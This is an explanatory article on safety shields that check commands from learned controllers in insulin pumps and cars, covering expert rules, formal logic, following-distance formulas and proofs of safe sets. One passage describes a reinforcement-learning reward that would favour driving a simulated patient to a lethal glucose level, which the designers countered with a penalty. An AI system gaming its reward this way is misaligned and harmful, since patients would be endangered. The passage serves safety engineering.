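# Combining expert safety constraints and operating data to shield learned controllers in cars and medical devices

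## The control loop, the shield and its two sources of knowledge

A shield is software that checks each command from an automatic controller before a machine carries it out, and blocks or replaces the command if it would lead to harm. Engineers also call it a safety filter, a runtime monitor or a safety engine. Shields matter more now that some controllers use neural networks, because a network's behaviour depends on thousands of numerical parameters and nobody can check it by reading them.

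A shield needs some knowledge of what a command will do in order to judge it. Domain specialists can write part of this knowledge as expert constraints, such as a limit on how fast a patient's glucose may fall. The rest can come from closed-loop operating data, which are records of states and commands taken while the controller acts on a real or simulated process and reacts to the result. Zhou's doctoral dissertation, *Context-Aware Assurance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), combined both sources in one design and applied it to insulin delivery for diabetes and to driver assistance in cars.

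### Two control loops

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to dose it themselves. Automated insulin delivery, also called the artificial pancreas, takes over much of this work. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts as a feedback loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, a control algorithm computes a dose from the readings, and a pump delivers it. The next readings reflect that dose and anything the patient has eaten since.

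Each round of measuring, computing and acting is a control cycle. A cycle takes five minutes, so there are 288 in a day. The loop has two delays: the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood, and rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak. At any moment, therefore, the patient carries insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted, which clinicians call insulin on board.

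A car following another car runs the same kind of loop in fractions of a second. Its sensors measure the gap and the closing speed, its controller computes an acceleration or braking force, and the next measurement shows the effect.

In either loop, the state $x_t$ is the set of quantities that describe the process at cycle $t$, such as glucose, insulin on board and their rates of change for a pump, or gap and speeds for a car. The controller sends a command $u_t$ to the pump or the brakes, and this command moves the process to a new state $x_{t+1}$. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm. For insulin delivery, the usual limits are 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood). Low glucose can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, while high glucose damages tissue over years. Time in range, the most common measure of success, is the share of time a patient spends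 between those limits.

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible states into three regions. The hazardous region contains the hazards, and the safe region contains the states the controller aims for. In the possibly hazardous region between them, a hazard follows unless a command returns the process to safety, and at least one such command is available. A command is unsafe if it takes the process into this middle region and a hazard then occurs while the command still has an effect.

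The regions are easy to compute for the car, and they depend on the closing speed as well as the gap. Suppose that the gap is 30 metres, the car ahead holds its speed and the follower can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If both cars drive equally fast, the state is safe. If the follower is closing at 10 metres per second, it needs two seconds and 10 metres of gap to match speeds, so braking still prevents a collision, which would otherwise happen after three seconds. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, it would need 40 metres, so no command can prevent the crash.

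*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later shield for insulin delivery, draws the regions differently. It sets the safe region at 120 to 150 mg/dL and the hazardous region below 70 and above 180, and treats everything else as possibly hazardous. A steady 100 mg/dL, which clinicians would welcome, is therefore possibly hazardous. So is a reading of 90 with a lot of insulin on board, even if the pump can no longer stop the fall in glucose.

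### Good averages and bad commands

A conventional controller computes its command from an explicit formula or model. Proportional-integral-derivative control, for instance, responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Model-predictive control uses equations to forecast glucose and picks the dose predicted to keep it closest to the target. A learned controller replaces the formula with a neural network or another model fitted to data.

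Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, built an early example. Their network takes in the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 values of each, and outputs the next dose. They trained it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on simulated patients. After each dose, the training program computed a reward, the negative of a risk score that rises as glucose moves away from the middle of its range, and more steeply on the low side. The program then adjusted the network to increase the expected sum of rewards.

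Across 2.1 million simulated hours, the approach cut median risk from the baseline controllers' 8.34 to 4.24. But the objective was an expected sum of rewards, and a controller that does well on average can still occasionally issue a terrible command. The reward was always negative, so a run that ended early accumulated less of it. Since runs ended when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, the reward on its own favoured driving a patient to a lethal level as fast as possible. Fox and colleagues foresaw this and added a penalty of 100,000 for ending a run that way. They also warned that reinforcement learning with deep networks often does badly in the worst case, and that the common practice of testing a finished network on a handful of runs produces unrealistic estimates.

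So-called safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for dangerous states and trains the controller to keep that cost under a limit. As Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the usual constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $C$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ discounts later costs and $d$ is the limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expectation, so this is again an average. If $d$ is 10, a controller that runs up a cost of 1,000 on one day in a hundred and none on the others satisfies it. The average also runs over the training conditions, and use brings distribution shift, a difference between those conditions and the ones the controller then meets.

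The range of the network's output limits the size of a single command. Fox and colleagues scaled their network's output so that the largest dose in five minutes roughly equals the patient's normal dose for a meal. That limit is sensible for someone who is eating, but a dose well below it could seriously harm someone who is asleep.

Imitating a trusted controller reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot trial in which six adults used AIDANET, a tiny neural network that stands in for a model-predictive controller. In a retrospective comparison, 99 percent of the network's small doses differed from the original's by less than 0.0317 units, and none differed while glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The remaining 1 percent have no stated bound,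 and they would amount to nearly three doses a day if the pump doses at every cycle. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) traces the use of shields in robotics to the same long-standing problem, that a learned controller can work well on average and still need a check for rare states.

### What a shield does

"Shielding" covers four jobs, and a given design may do only some of them.

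The shield first forecasts the coming states and checks whether any lie in the hazardous region. The time left until the earliest such state is the mitigation deadline. Some systems then only raise an alarm and leave the response to the patient or driver.

Blocking a dangerous command means stopping it before it reaches the pump or the brakes. Zhou and colleagues designed their 2021 shield as a wrapper around the controller, with access only to the sensor readings going in and the commands coming out, so that it can block a bad dose whether the cause is a software fault, an attack or a poor algorithm. Blocking can also be partial. The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested lowers the probability of a risky action but does not reduce it to zero.

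A preemptive action is an intervention based on the forecast, made before the hazard occurs. In the car, this means braking while the 10-metre gap is still large enough.

A corrective action is a command that the shield issues in place of the controller's own. It can come after the hazard or before it, and if it comes before, it is also preemptive. The two applications differ most in how they can correct. A car can brake and accelerate, but a pump can only add insulin or withhold it, and cannot remove what it has already delivered. Zhou and colleagues said this limited how many hazards their shield could prevent. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the shield compensates by recommending carbohydrate, for example 15 grams when glucose drops below 60 mg/dL, which works if the patient is awake and eats it.

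### Where rules fail and where data fail

Doctors can read rules, but a simple rule can miss context. Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and that the sensor reads 170. If no insulin is still active from earlier doses, one more unit brings the patient to 130. If two units are still active, glucose is already falling toward 90, and the extra unit takes it to 50, low enough to cause a seizure. A rule based only on the reading, or only on the size of the dose, treats both cases alike. Clinicians call this build-up insulin stacking, and Kwon and colleagues give it as the reason fixed rules often miss delayed danger.

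A better rule depends on the context. One in the 2021 set from Zhou and colleagues forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board exceeds a threshold. Analysts can derive such rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for identifying which commands are unsafe in which contexts, and can write them in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. The expert decides the form of the rule, and an optimisation program can fit the threshold, which differs from patient to patient, to operating data. Even with a fitted threshold, the rule specifies only the direction of the change in insulin, not the amount.

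A model fitted to data does give amounts, but they can be based on false physiology. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two neural networks on six weeks of recordings from one patient. The networks were almost equally accurate, with typical errors over 30 minutes of 21.43 and 21.67 mg/dL. But an analysis of how each input affected the forecast showed that the slightly more accurate network associated insulin with *rising* glucose.

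The error comes from the recordings, because people take insulin when they eat, in proportion to the meal. Insulin therefore comes just before a rise in glucose, and a network that is trained only on such data can attribute the rise to the insulin. The other network had an additional layer that processed insulin and carbohydrate beforehand, and it predicted both effects in the right direction. Prendin and colleagues then let each network recommend correction doses in simulated replays of five periods after meals. The network that had insulin's effect backwards recommended none, leaving time in range at 60.9 percent. The other network's recommendations, based on its 30-minute forecasts, raised it to 80.7 percent. This is only a demonstration, with one patient and five meals, but it bears directly on shields because a shield has to forecast what *would* happen under a command that the patient's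 records may never contain. Forecasting error on ordinary days does not measure that ability, and a shield that relied on a network with insulin's effect backwards could pass an overdose as harmless.

Recovery plans can go wrong in a similar way. When Zhou and colleagues used a planning algorithm without expert constraints to find a path back to safe glucose, the path included a sharp turn that the body responds too slowly to follow. *KnowSafe* therefore limits the change in glucose to between −5 and +3 mg/dL per five minutes.

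### Three arrangements

The literature uses the same terms for systems that learn different components from data, so it helps to check which component was learned when reading a result.

In reinforcement learning, the term "shielding" was first used for a learned controller with a rule-based shield. The shield is derived from formal logic or known equations of motion, and the controller can be completely opaque. Most mathematical proofs about shields concern this arrangement, because proving anything about a shield requires writing it down explicitly.

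The reverse arrangement is a conventional controller with a learned shield. The best-known insulin experiments use it, including the fault-injection studies, in which researchers deliberately corrupt values inside the controller and observe the effects. The 2021 monitor and *KnowSafe* both guard two conventional insulin controllers, Basal-Bolus and the open-source OpenAPS. The monitor consists of expert rules, and only their thresholds are learned. *KnowSafe* uses neural networks that are penalized during training whenever their output breaks an expert constraint.

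Kwon and colleagues tested a system in which a neural network sets the dose and the shield uses a second model, also fitted to data, to forecast the dose's effects. The simulated patients in their test were not used to train the controller.

Driving simulations vary in this respect, so each needs checking. Most clinical trials and field records of insulin systems involve conventional controllers, because established commercial devices use them. Neural-network controllers have reached patients only in small pilot studies.

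Because of this distinction, a shield's success against faults injected into a conventional controller is encouraging for learned controllers but does not test them. The injected faults occur at random times, whatever the patient's state, but a learned controller's own mistakes are likely to cluster in states that were rare in its training. A shield fitted to similar data may forecast poorly in those same states.

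### Two kinds of error and four kinds of evidence

A shield can raise a false alarm, predicting a hazard that would not have occurred, or miss a hazard that does occur. A missed hazard leaves the patient or driver in danger without a warning. A false alarm can also cause harm, because a shield that acts on one replaces a good command with a needless one. Zhou and colleagues count the new hazards that arise this way as part of a shield's risk. At 288 cycles a day, a false-alarm rate of one percent per cycle means about three false alarms a day, and people learn to ignore or switch off a device that interrupts them that often. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms, and predicting further ahead leaves more time to act but makes the forecast less accurate. Published rates also depend on whether the researchers counted single cycles or whole runs, so they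 can be compared only if they were counted the same way.

Each kind of evidence reaches a different part of the problem:

- A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, for instance that the forecast error stays below some bound, and leaves open whether a real patient or road meets them.
- Simulation allows faults that nobody could responsibly cause in a patient, and its results are as good as the simulator.
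- Clinical trials measure what happens to people, though usually too few of them, over too short a time, for rare failures to appear.
- Field records do contain the rare failures, often without the hours of uneventful use that one would need to work out a rate.

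## Expert analysis that turns hazards into checkable rules

Someone has to decide which commands a shield should stop, and most tests of shields don't check that decision. If a specialist decides by intuition, nobody can tell which cases the specialist forgot. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to avoid and works backwards to the commands that could cause them. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. For example, a pump can deliver exactly the commanded dose and still kill its user if that dose was wrong at the time.

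### From losses to unsafe commands

Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, applied the method to automatic emergency braking. They first listed the losses (death or injury, property damage and reputational damage) and the hazards that could lead to each, such as too small a gap to a car or pedestrian ahead. They then drew a diagram of which component commands which, with the driver at the top, the brake and throttle controllers in the middle and the mechanical parts at the bottom.

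For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether a hazard could follow in four cases: the controller omits the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the braking command, Gautham and colleagues found that the car might brake too weakly or not at all before a collision, brake on a clear road, brake late, or release the brakes too soon. Context matters in each case, since braking that prevents a collision on a dry road can come too late on snow.

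Zhou and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into a fixed procedure for their 2021 insulin shield:

1. With clinicians' help, the analyst names the accidents and hazards. The accidents were the complications of low and of high glucose, and the hazards were too much insulin and too little.
2. The analyst chooses quantities that the shield can observe. They chose glucose, insulin on board and the rate of change of each. The shield can estimate insulin on board from the pump's past deliveries, so it needs no extra sensor.
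3. A person or a program lists every pairing of a context with a command. The commands were to decrease, increase, stop or keep the insulin rate. If glucose and insulin on board can each lie on either side of a boundary, and each can be rising, steady or falling, there are 36 contexts and 144 pairings.
4. The analyst marks the pairings that could lead to a hazard, by hand or with the help of simulation.
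5. For each unsafe context, the analyst looks for commands that would return the patient to safety.

The 2021 analysis produced twelve rules about unsafe commands. *KnowSafe*, the later shield from Zhou and colleagues, has ten rules about corrective commands. The table below merges the two sets. "Low" and "high" insulin on board mean below and above a threshold that can vary by rule.

| Glucose | Insulin on board | Forbidden commands (2021) | Corrective commands (*KnowSafe*) |
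|---|---|---|---|
| Above target, rising | Low, falling | Decrease, keep, stop | Increase |
| Above target, rising | Low, steady | Decrease, keep, stop | Increase or keep |
| Above target, falling | Low, with any trend | Decrease, stop | Increase or keep |
| Above target, any trend | Low | Stop | Anything except stop |
| Below target, falling | High, rising | Increase, keep | Stop |
| Below target, falling | High, steady | Increase, keep | Decrease or stop |
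| Below target, falling | High, falling | Increase | Decrease or stop |
| Below a fixed low limit | Any | Anything except stop | Stop |

### Two rules, symbol by symbol

A computer can check these rules once someone has written them in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. This is the 2021 rule against decreasing insulin in the context of the table's top row:

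$$G_{[t_0,t_e]}\big((BG>BGT \wedge BG'>0)\wedge(IOB'<0\wedge IOB<\beta_1)\Rightarrow \neg u_1\big)$$

The formula means that whenever blood glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is falling and below $\beta_1$, the controller must not decrease insulin. The operator $G$, "globally", requires this to hold at every moment from the start of operation, $t_0$, to the end, $t_e$. $BG$ is blood glucose, $BGT$ is its target, $IOB$ is insulin on board, and $u_1$ is the command to decrease insulin. A prime marks a rate of change, so $BG'>0$ means that glucose is rising. The symbols $\wedge$, $\Rightarrow$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "implies" and "not".

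The corresponding rule in *KnowSafe* requires a command instead of forbidding one:

$$G_{[t_0,t_e]}\big(F_{[0,t_s]}(u_2)\;\mathcal{S}\;(BG>BGT\wedge BG'>0\wedge IOB'<0\wedge IOB<\beta_1)\big)$$

Here $u_2$ is the command to increase insulin, $F_{[0,t_s]}$ ("eventually") requires that command within the next $t_s$ minutes, and $\mathcal{S}$ means "since". The rule is intended to mean that once the patient enters this context, the controller must increase insulin within $t_s$ minutes. If $t_s$ were ten minutes, the controller would have two control cycles to do so.

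Taken literally, the formula requires more than that. "A since B" is usually defined as true only if B has already happened, so a patient whose glucose never rises above target would violate the rule. The implication $G(\text{context}\Rightarrow F_{[0,t_s]}(u_2))$ would express the intended meaning. The error does no harm in *KnowSafe*, where the training program only looks up which commands each context permits, but a monitor that evaluated the formula as written would raise alarms about a healthy patient.

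The experts left $\beta_1$ blank, for the optimisation program to fit to runs that ended in a hazard. Each of the twelve rules has one such blank. The time limit $t_s$ is also blank, and Zhou and colleagues gave only an upper bound for it, the estimated time between a fault and the hazard that follows. Several rules apply when insulin on board is steady, written $IOB'=0$, but a computed estimate almost never stays exactly the same, so the programmer must also choose a threshold, not shown in the formulas, for how small a change counts as none.

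### A following distance built on four assumptions

The braking analysis by Gautham and colleagues produced the constraint that the car must always keep a safe distance from the most important object ahead, but it does not specify that distance in metres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, supplied a formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises the legal duty of care, under which drivers must take reasonable care but need not prepare for everything that others could conceivably do.

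For two cars travelling in the same direction, the formula covers the case in which the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower notices late, may even be accelerating during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes no harder than it must. With $v_r$ for the rear car's speed and $v_f$ for the front car's, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min}=\Big[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big]_+$$

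The first two terms are the distance the follower covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, where $b_{\min}$ is the least braking it must apply. The last is the leader's braking distance, where $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking it is assumed to apply. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The follower accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the leader brakes at 8 m/s² at most. With a one-second response, the follower can cover 21 metres and reach 22 m/s before braking, then need another 60.5 metres to stop. The leader can stop in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is $21+60.5-25=56.5$ metres. With a half-second response, the minimum is $10.25+55.1-25=40.4$ metres.

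Other assumptions matter about as much. Each row below changes the one-second case only as stated:

| Change | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response takes half a second | 40.4 m |
| Follower does not accelerate while responding | 45.0 m |
| Follower brakes at 5 m/s² or more | 44.4 m |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 48.2 m |
| Snow halves both cars' braking limits | 92.0 m |

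RSS also prescribes a response once the gap falls below the minimum. The follower may accelerate by no more than the assumed amount during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the situation is safe. Like the corrective insulin rule, this rule has a context, a command and a time limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the model prevents collisions in the direction of travel. The proof does not establish which parameter values are right for a given car and road.

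Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that setting the parameters involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness. If the leader brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the guarantee no longer applies and the cars may collide. Raising $b_{\max}$ makes this less likely but lengthens the required gap. With no limit on the leader's braking, the follower must treat every car ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 81.5 metres in the example. They argued that regulation should set reasonable values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between road conditions.

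Regulators have already chosen values for a related model. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the parameters of the driver model in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping: a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 m/s², full braking at 6 m/s² and a leader that brakes at up to 7 m/s². At 20 m/s, this model driver starts to react when the gap falls below about 40.4 metres. That happens to match the half-second RSS result, although almost all the assumptions differ.

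### Fitting the distance to recorded driving

Measurements from recorded driving can replace some of these choices. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) calibrated the model on everyday driving and needed few collisions or near-collisions. Elli (2021) presented a calibration of this kind. A search program adjusts the parameters to bring the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps that drivers kept, and separate constraints cross-check the results for safe and safety-critical events.

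Elli then changed the response time from 1.92 seconds to 0.5, the value she assumed for an automated car. With the other values from the worked example unchanged, this cuts the minimum distance from 88.1 metres to 40.4. The automated car's response time has to come from its own operating data, because data on human driving can only show how quickly people respond.

That time also has to include the delay before a command takes full effect. In *Optimization of Adaptive Cruise Control Strategies Based on the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Model* (2025), a simulated car took 0.65 seconds to reach 63 percent of a commanded acceleration. If its brakes were equally slow, half a second would not be enough even with instant perception. The study took its key parameters from a car-following model calibrated on Shanghai drivers, and it identified the response time and two braking parameters as the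 critical ones. It also changed the RSS distance from a hard limit to a target, which the controller can miss without breaking any rule, so this version no longer works as a shield.

Other recent work aims to shorten the distances or extend them to new situations. *ScenePilot* (2026) explains that the long response window and cautious braking limits can overstate the gap needed to avoid a collision. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) also judged the original distance too conservative. It replaced the formula's maximum-acceleration term, among other changes, and tested the result on freeway driving recorded in Shanghai. The replaced term accounts for 11.5 of the 56.5 metres in the worked example. *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment* (2025) calibrated RSS for conflicts with pedestrians, also using Shanghai data. *SafeCast*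 (2025), which forecasts the movements of surrounding traffic, infers acceleration and braking limits from recorded trajectories but keeps a fixed reaction time of 0.8 seconds on highways.

Recordings are a weak guide to $b_{\max}$, which should bound the hardest braking the follower will ever face. Ordinary traffic contains little emergency braking, so a limit fitted to it can be too low, which makes the required gap too short. Fitting to the gaps people keep has a similar problem, because people often follow too closely and a good fit reproduces that habit.

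A single set of values also fails when the road changes, as the snow row shows. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limits while the car is driving. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in the front-camera image. A fixed mapping converts these labels into two numbers, one for the friction between tyres and road and one for how reliably the car can see ahead. Lower friction reduces the braking and steering that the car may count on. Braking and steering also share the available grip, so a tyre already gripping hard in a curve has less left for braking. Poorer visibility increases the required gap. The expert rule therefore adapts to the context, but the safe distance now depends on correct labels.

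### What the lists leave out

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their shield's performance depends heavily on how accurate and complete the insulin rules are. They argued that the analysis needs only a few variables and that working with domain experts reduces manual errors. With so few variables, anyone can check the contexts by hand, and doing so reveals several gaps in the rules.

No rule forbids decreasing insulin when glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is low but increasing, yet the rules do forbid it in the milder case where glucose is already falling. A patient whose glucose stays at 250 mg/dL is almost unprotected against too little insulin, because the only rule against it that applies to steady glucose is the one that forbids stopping insulin.

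The largest gap is in preventing overdoses. Apart from the fixed low limit, every rule against too much insulin applies only when glucose is below target and falling. The patient from the previous section has a reading of 170 mg/dL and two units still active, and one more unit would bring glucose down to 50. If the target is 120, no rule forbids that extra unit. The rules start to apply once glucose has fallen below 120, and by then the pump can only withhold further insulin. Fitting the thresholds cannot fix this, because it only changes where existing rules apply and cannot add the missing rule.

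Some gaps come from the choice of variables. None of the four quantities represents food, so the rules can block insulin for a patient who is about to eat. The 2021 tests could not have revealed this problem because their simulated patients ate nothing. The rules also omit duration, even though it is one of STPA's four cases, so a slight increase counts the same whether it lasts for one cycle or twenty.

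The rules also depend on sensor readings, which Zhou and colleagues assumed were correct. Gautham and colleagues examined what could cause each unsafe command and placed separate monitors on the sensor data, the communication network and the controller's logic.

Driving rules have the same kind of gap. Yang and colleagues' model can label a road only as dry, wet or snow-covered. They took the categories from their simulator and added the snow by hand. A car on black ice would therefore get the limits for one of those three surfaces, most likely dry or wet.

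### Disagreement and conflict

Both sets of insulin rules come from one research group, so we can't tell from them whether another team would write the same rules. Testing that would require giving several teams the same control diagram and comparing the pairings they mark as unsafe. Even these two sets, which share two authors, conflict in one case. When glucose is above target and rising and insulin on board is low and steady, the 2021 rules forbid keeping the insulin rate unchanged, while *KnowSafe* accepts it as a correction. A shield that used both could issue a correction and then flag it as unsafe. In every other case in the table, the 2021 rules allow the corrective commands.

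Rules within a single set can also contradict each other, and in the 2021 rules this can happen in one place. The controller must stop insulin when glucose is below a fitted low limit, and it must not stop insulin when glucose is above the target and little insulin is on board. If the fitting program set the low limit above the target, both rules could apply to a reading between the two, and no command would satisfy both. The program therefore has to keep the limit below the target, which leaves at least one command available in every context.

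RSS avoids most such conflicts because each surrounding car sets only an upper limit on the follower's acceleration. If three cars set limits of +1, −2 and −4 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a rule making a car speed up when another approached fast from behind would set a lower limit, which could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead. Insulin rules cannot avoid such conflicts altogether, because both too much and too little insulin are dangerous.

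Finding conflicts in a larger set of rules requires formal logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had given RSS as equations of motion without formalising the rules themselves, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. The paper proposed a version of RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions.

Language models could take over some of this work, such as marking the unsafe pairings and translating them into logic. But a wrong rule can look as convincing as a correct one, as the misplaced "since" shows, and it would still pass a syntax check. Yang and colleagues gave their model a narrower task, choosing among fixed labels. A program checks that every answer uses an allowed label, and the separate mapping supplies the numbers because language models are less reliable with precise values. Rules drafted by a language model would need at least the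 checks that exposed the gaps above: going through every context, confirming that each leaves a command available, and running the rules on cases that the drafter did not choose.

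## Mathematical proof of what a shield can guarantee

The expert rules allow the extra unit of insulin for the patient at 170 mg/dL with two units still active, and the harm comes an hour or two later. To prove that a shield prevents such delayed harm, engineers look for a set of states in which the machine is safe now and can stay safe.

### Sets that the machine never has to leave

A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one command keeps the process inside. In symbols, a set $S$ has this property if

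$$\forall x\in S\;\;\exists u\in U\;\;\forall w\in W:\quad f(x,u,w)\in S.$$

The symbols $\forall$ and $\exists$ mean "for every" and "there is". The model $f$ gives the next state, $U$ contains the commands the machine can carry out, and $W$ contains the disturbances the model allows for, such as wind.

The process starts in $S$, the shield allows only commands that keep it there, and at least one such command always exists. Therefore, if $S$ contains no hazards, the process never reaches one.

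For the car behind a leader that holds its speed, let $g$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $b$ the available braking. The set of states with $g\ge v^2/(2b)$ is control invariant. Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance $v^2/(2b)$ both shrink at rate $v$, so a gap that is long enough at the start remains long enough. In the earlier example with a 30-metre gap, the car closing at 10 m/s is inside the set and the one closing at 20 m/s is outside.

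*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) defines the losing set as the states from which a hazard is unavoidable. A car can spend seconds in the losing set before it hits anything, so blocking the last command before the collision is not enough.

The same reasoning gives the missing insulin rule. Let $G$ be glucose and $I$ the insulin on board, and suppose again that each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and that nothing else changes it. If the pump withholds insulin, glucose will settle at $G-40I$, so the states with $G-40I\ge 70$ form a control invariant set. The patient at 170 is inside this set, but one more unit would take them outside it. The largest dose that keeps them inside is half a unit.

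That guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that a unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the true drop is 50 mg/dL, the permitted half unit leads to a glucose of $170-2.5\times50=45$ mg/dL. The proof is still correct about the model, but the patient has severe hypoglycaemia.

For more complicated processes, a program can look for the set by elimination. It starts with all hazard-free states, removes those from which every command leads outside the remaining states, and repeats this until nothing changes. Kresse and colleagues note that the exact calculation can take too much computing power, and that for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can always decide which states are safe.

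### Switching to a simple controller

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller with a simple one that people can verify. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the simple one could still take over safely in the next cycle. Nobody has to understand the complex controller, so it can be a neural network.

The shield must check one cycle ahead when deciding whether to switch to the simple controller. Suppose the car is closing in at 10 m/s, the gap is 11 metres and the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s². Braking now needs 10 metres, so it still works. But if the network accelerates at 2 m/s² for another tenth of a second, the gap falls to 9.99 metres and braking then needs 10.4 metres, so the simple controller must take over now.

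For an insulin pump, the simple controller can just deliver no insulin. The weakness of this design is that a takeover discards the network's entire command, even if only a small part of the dose was excessive. The engineer also needs a rule for handing control back, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the edge of the set.

### Deriving a shield from written rules

A program can also construct a shield from expert rules in temporal logic. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a game between the shield and an opponent. In each cycle, the opponent chooses the sensor inputs and the controller's output, and the shield then chooses the output that reaches the machine. The shield loses if that output ever breaks a rule.

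An algorithm works backwards from the lost positions to find those from which the shield can always win, along with a winning reply for each. The finished shield stores these replies. The shield works with any controller because the opponent in the game could choose any output. If two rules contradict each other, the shield has no winning reply where both apply, so this method can expose conflicts before anyone uses the rules.

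The game treats conditions on measured quantities, such as "the error is below 0.2" and "the error is below 0.02", as separate statements that are each true or false. Without further information, a shield could set the first to false and the second to true, which no number satisfies. Wu and colleagues exclude such combinations in advance. While the machine runs, an optimisation program then picks a numerical value that meets the conditions and is close to recent values, so that the correction doesn't make the signal jump.

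The tests covered seven kinds of system, including cruise control and insulin dosing. Four cruise-control rules required the car to keep its distance, reach its cruising speed, never reverse and stop only if the car ahead stops. The program built a shield with 48 internal states from these rules in 0.55 seconds. Across the tests, corrections took at most half a millisecond.

The guarantee covers only the conditions in the rules. The insulin rule concerns the timing of a dose relative to a meal and does not include glucose, so a shield can enforce it perfectly while the patient gets the wrong dose.

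### Changing a command as little as possible

Projection keeps as much of the learned controller's command as safety allows. Let $\pi(x)$ be that command and $U_s(x)$ the set of commands that keep the process in the invariant set. The shield solves

$$\tilde u=\arg\min_{u}\;\lVert u-\pi(x)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\in U_s(x),$$

which means that it picks the safe command nearest to the original. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, used this form. A safe command passes unchanged. In the insulin example, a request for one unit becomes half a unit, whereas a Simplex shield would deliver none.

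When a command has several parts, "nearest" depends on how the engineer scales them. Braking force and turning rate have no common unit, so the choice of scale determines whether the shield changes the braking or the steering more.

Projection also tends to leave the process at the edge of the safe set, because the nearest safe command usually leads there. In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) warn that a safe set learned from data is most likely to be wrong at the edge, and suggest aiming slightly inside it.

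A control barrier function measures how far the process is from that edge. It is a function $h$ that is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. Stolz and colleagues required each command to satisfy

$$h(f(x,u))\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x),\qquad 0<\gamma\le1,$$

so that one cycle can use up at most a share $\gamma$ of the remaining margin. If the margin starts at $h_0$, it is still at least $(1-\gamma)^n h_0$ after $n$ cycles and never becomes negative.

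In the insulin example, $h=G-40I-70$, which is 20 mg/dL for the patient at 170. A dose of $u$ units lowers $h$ by $40u$, so the largest permitted dose is $20\gamma/40$. This is again half a unit when $\gamma=1$, but only a tenth of a unit when $\gamma=0.2$, and the controller then has to spread any further insulin over later cycles. A small $\gamma$ makes the shield intervene earlier and more gently.

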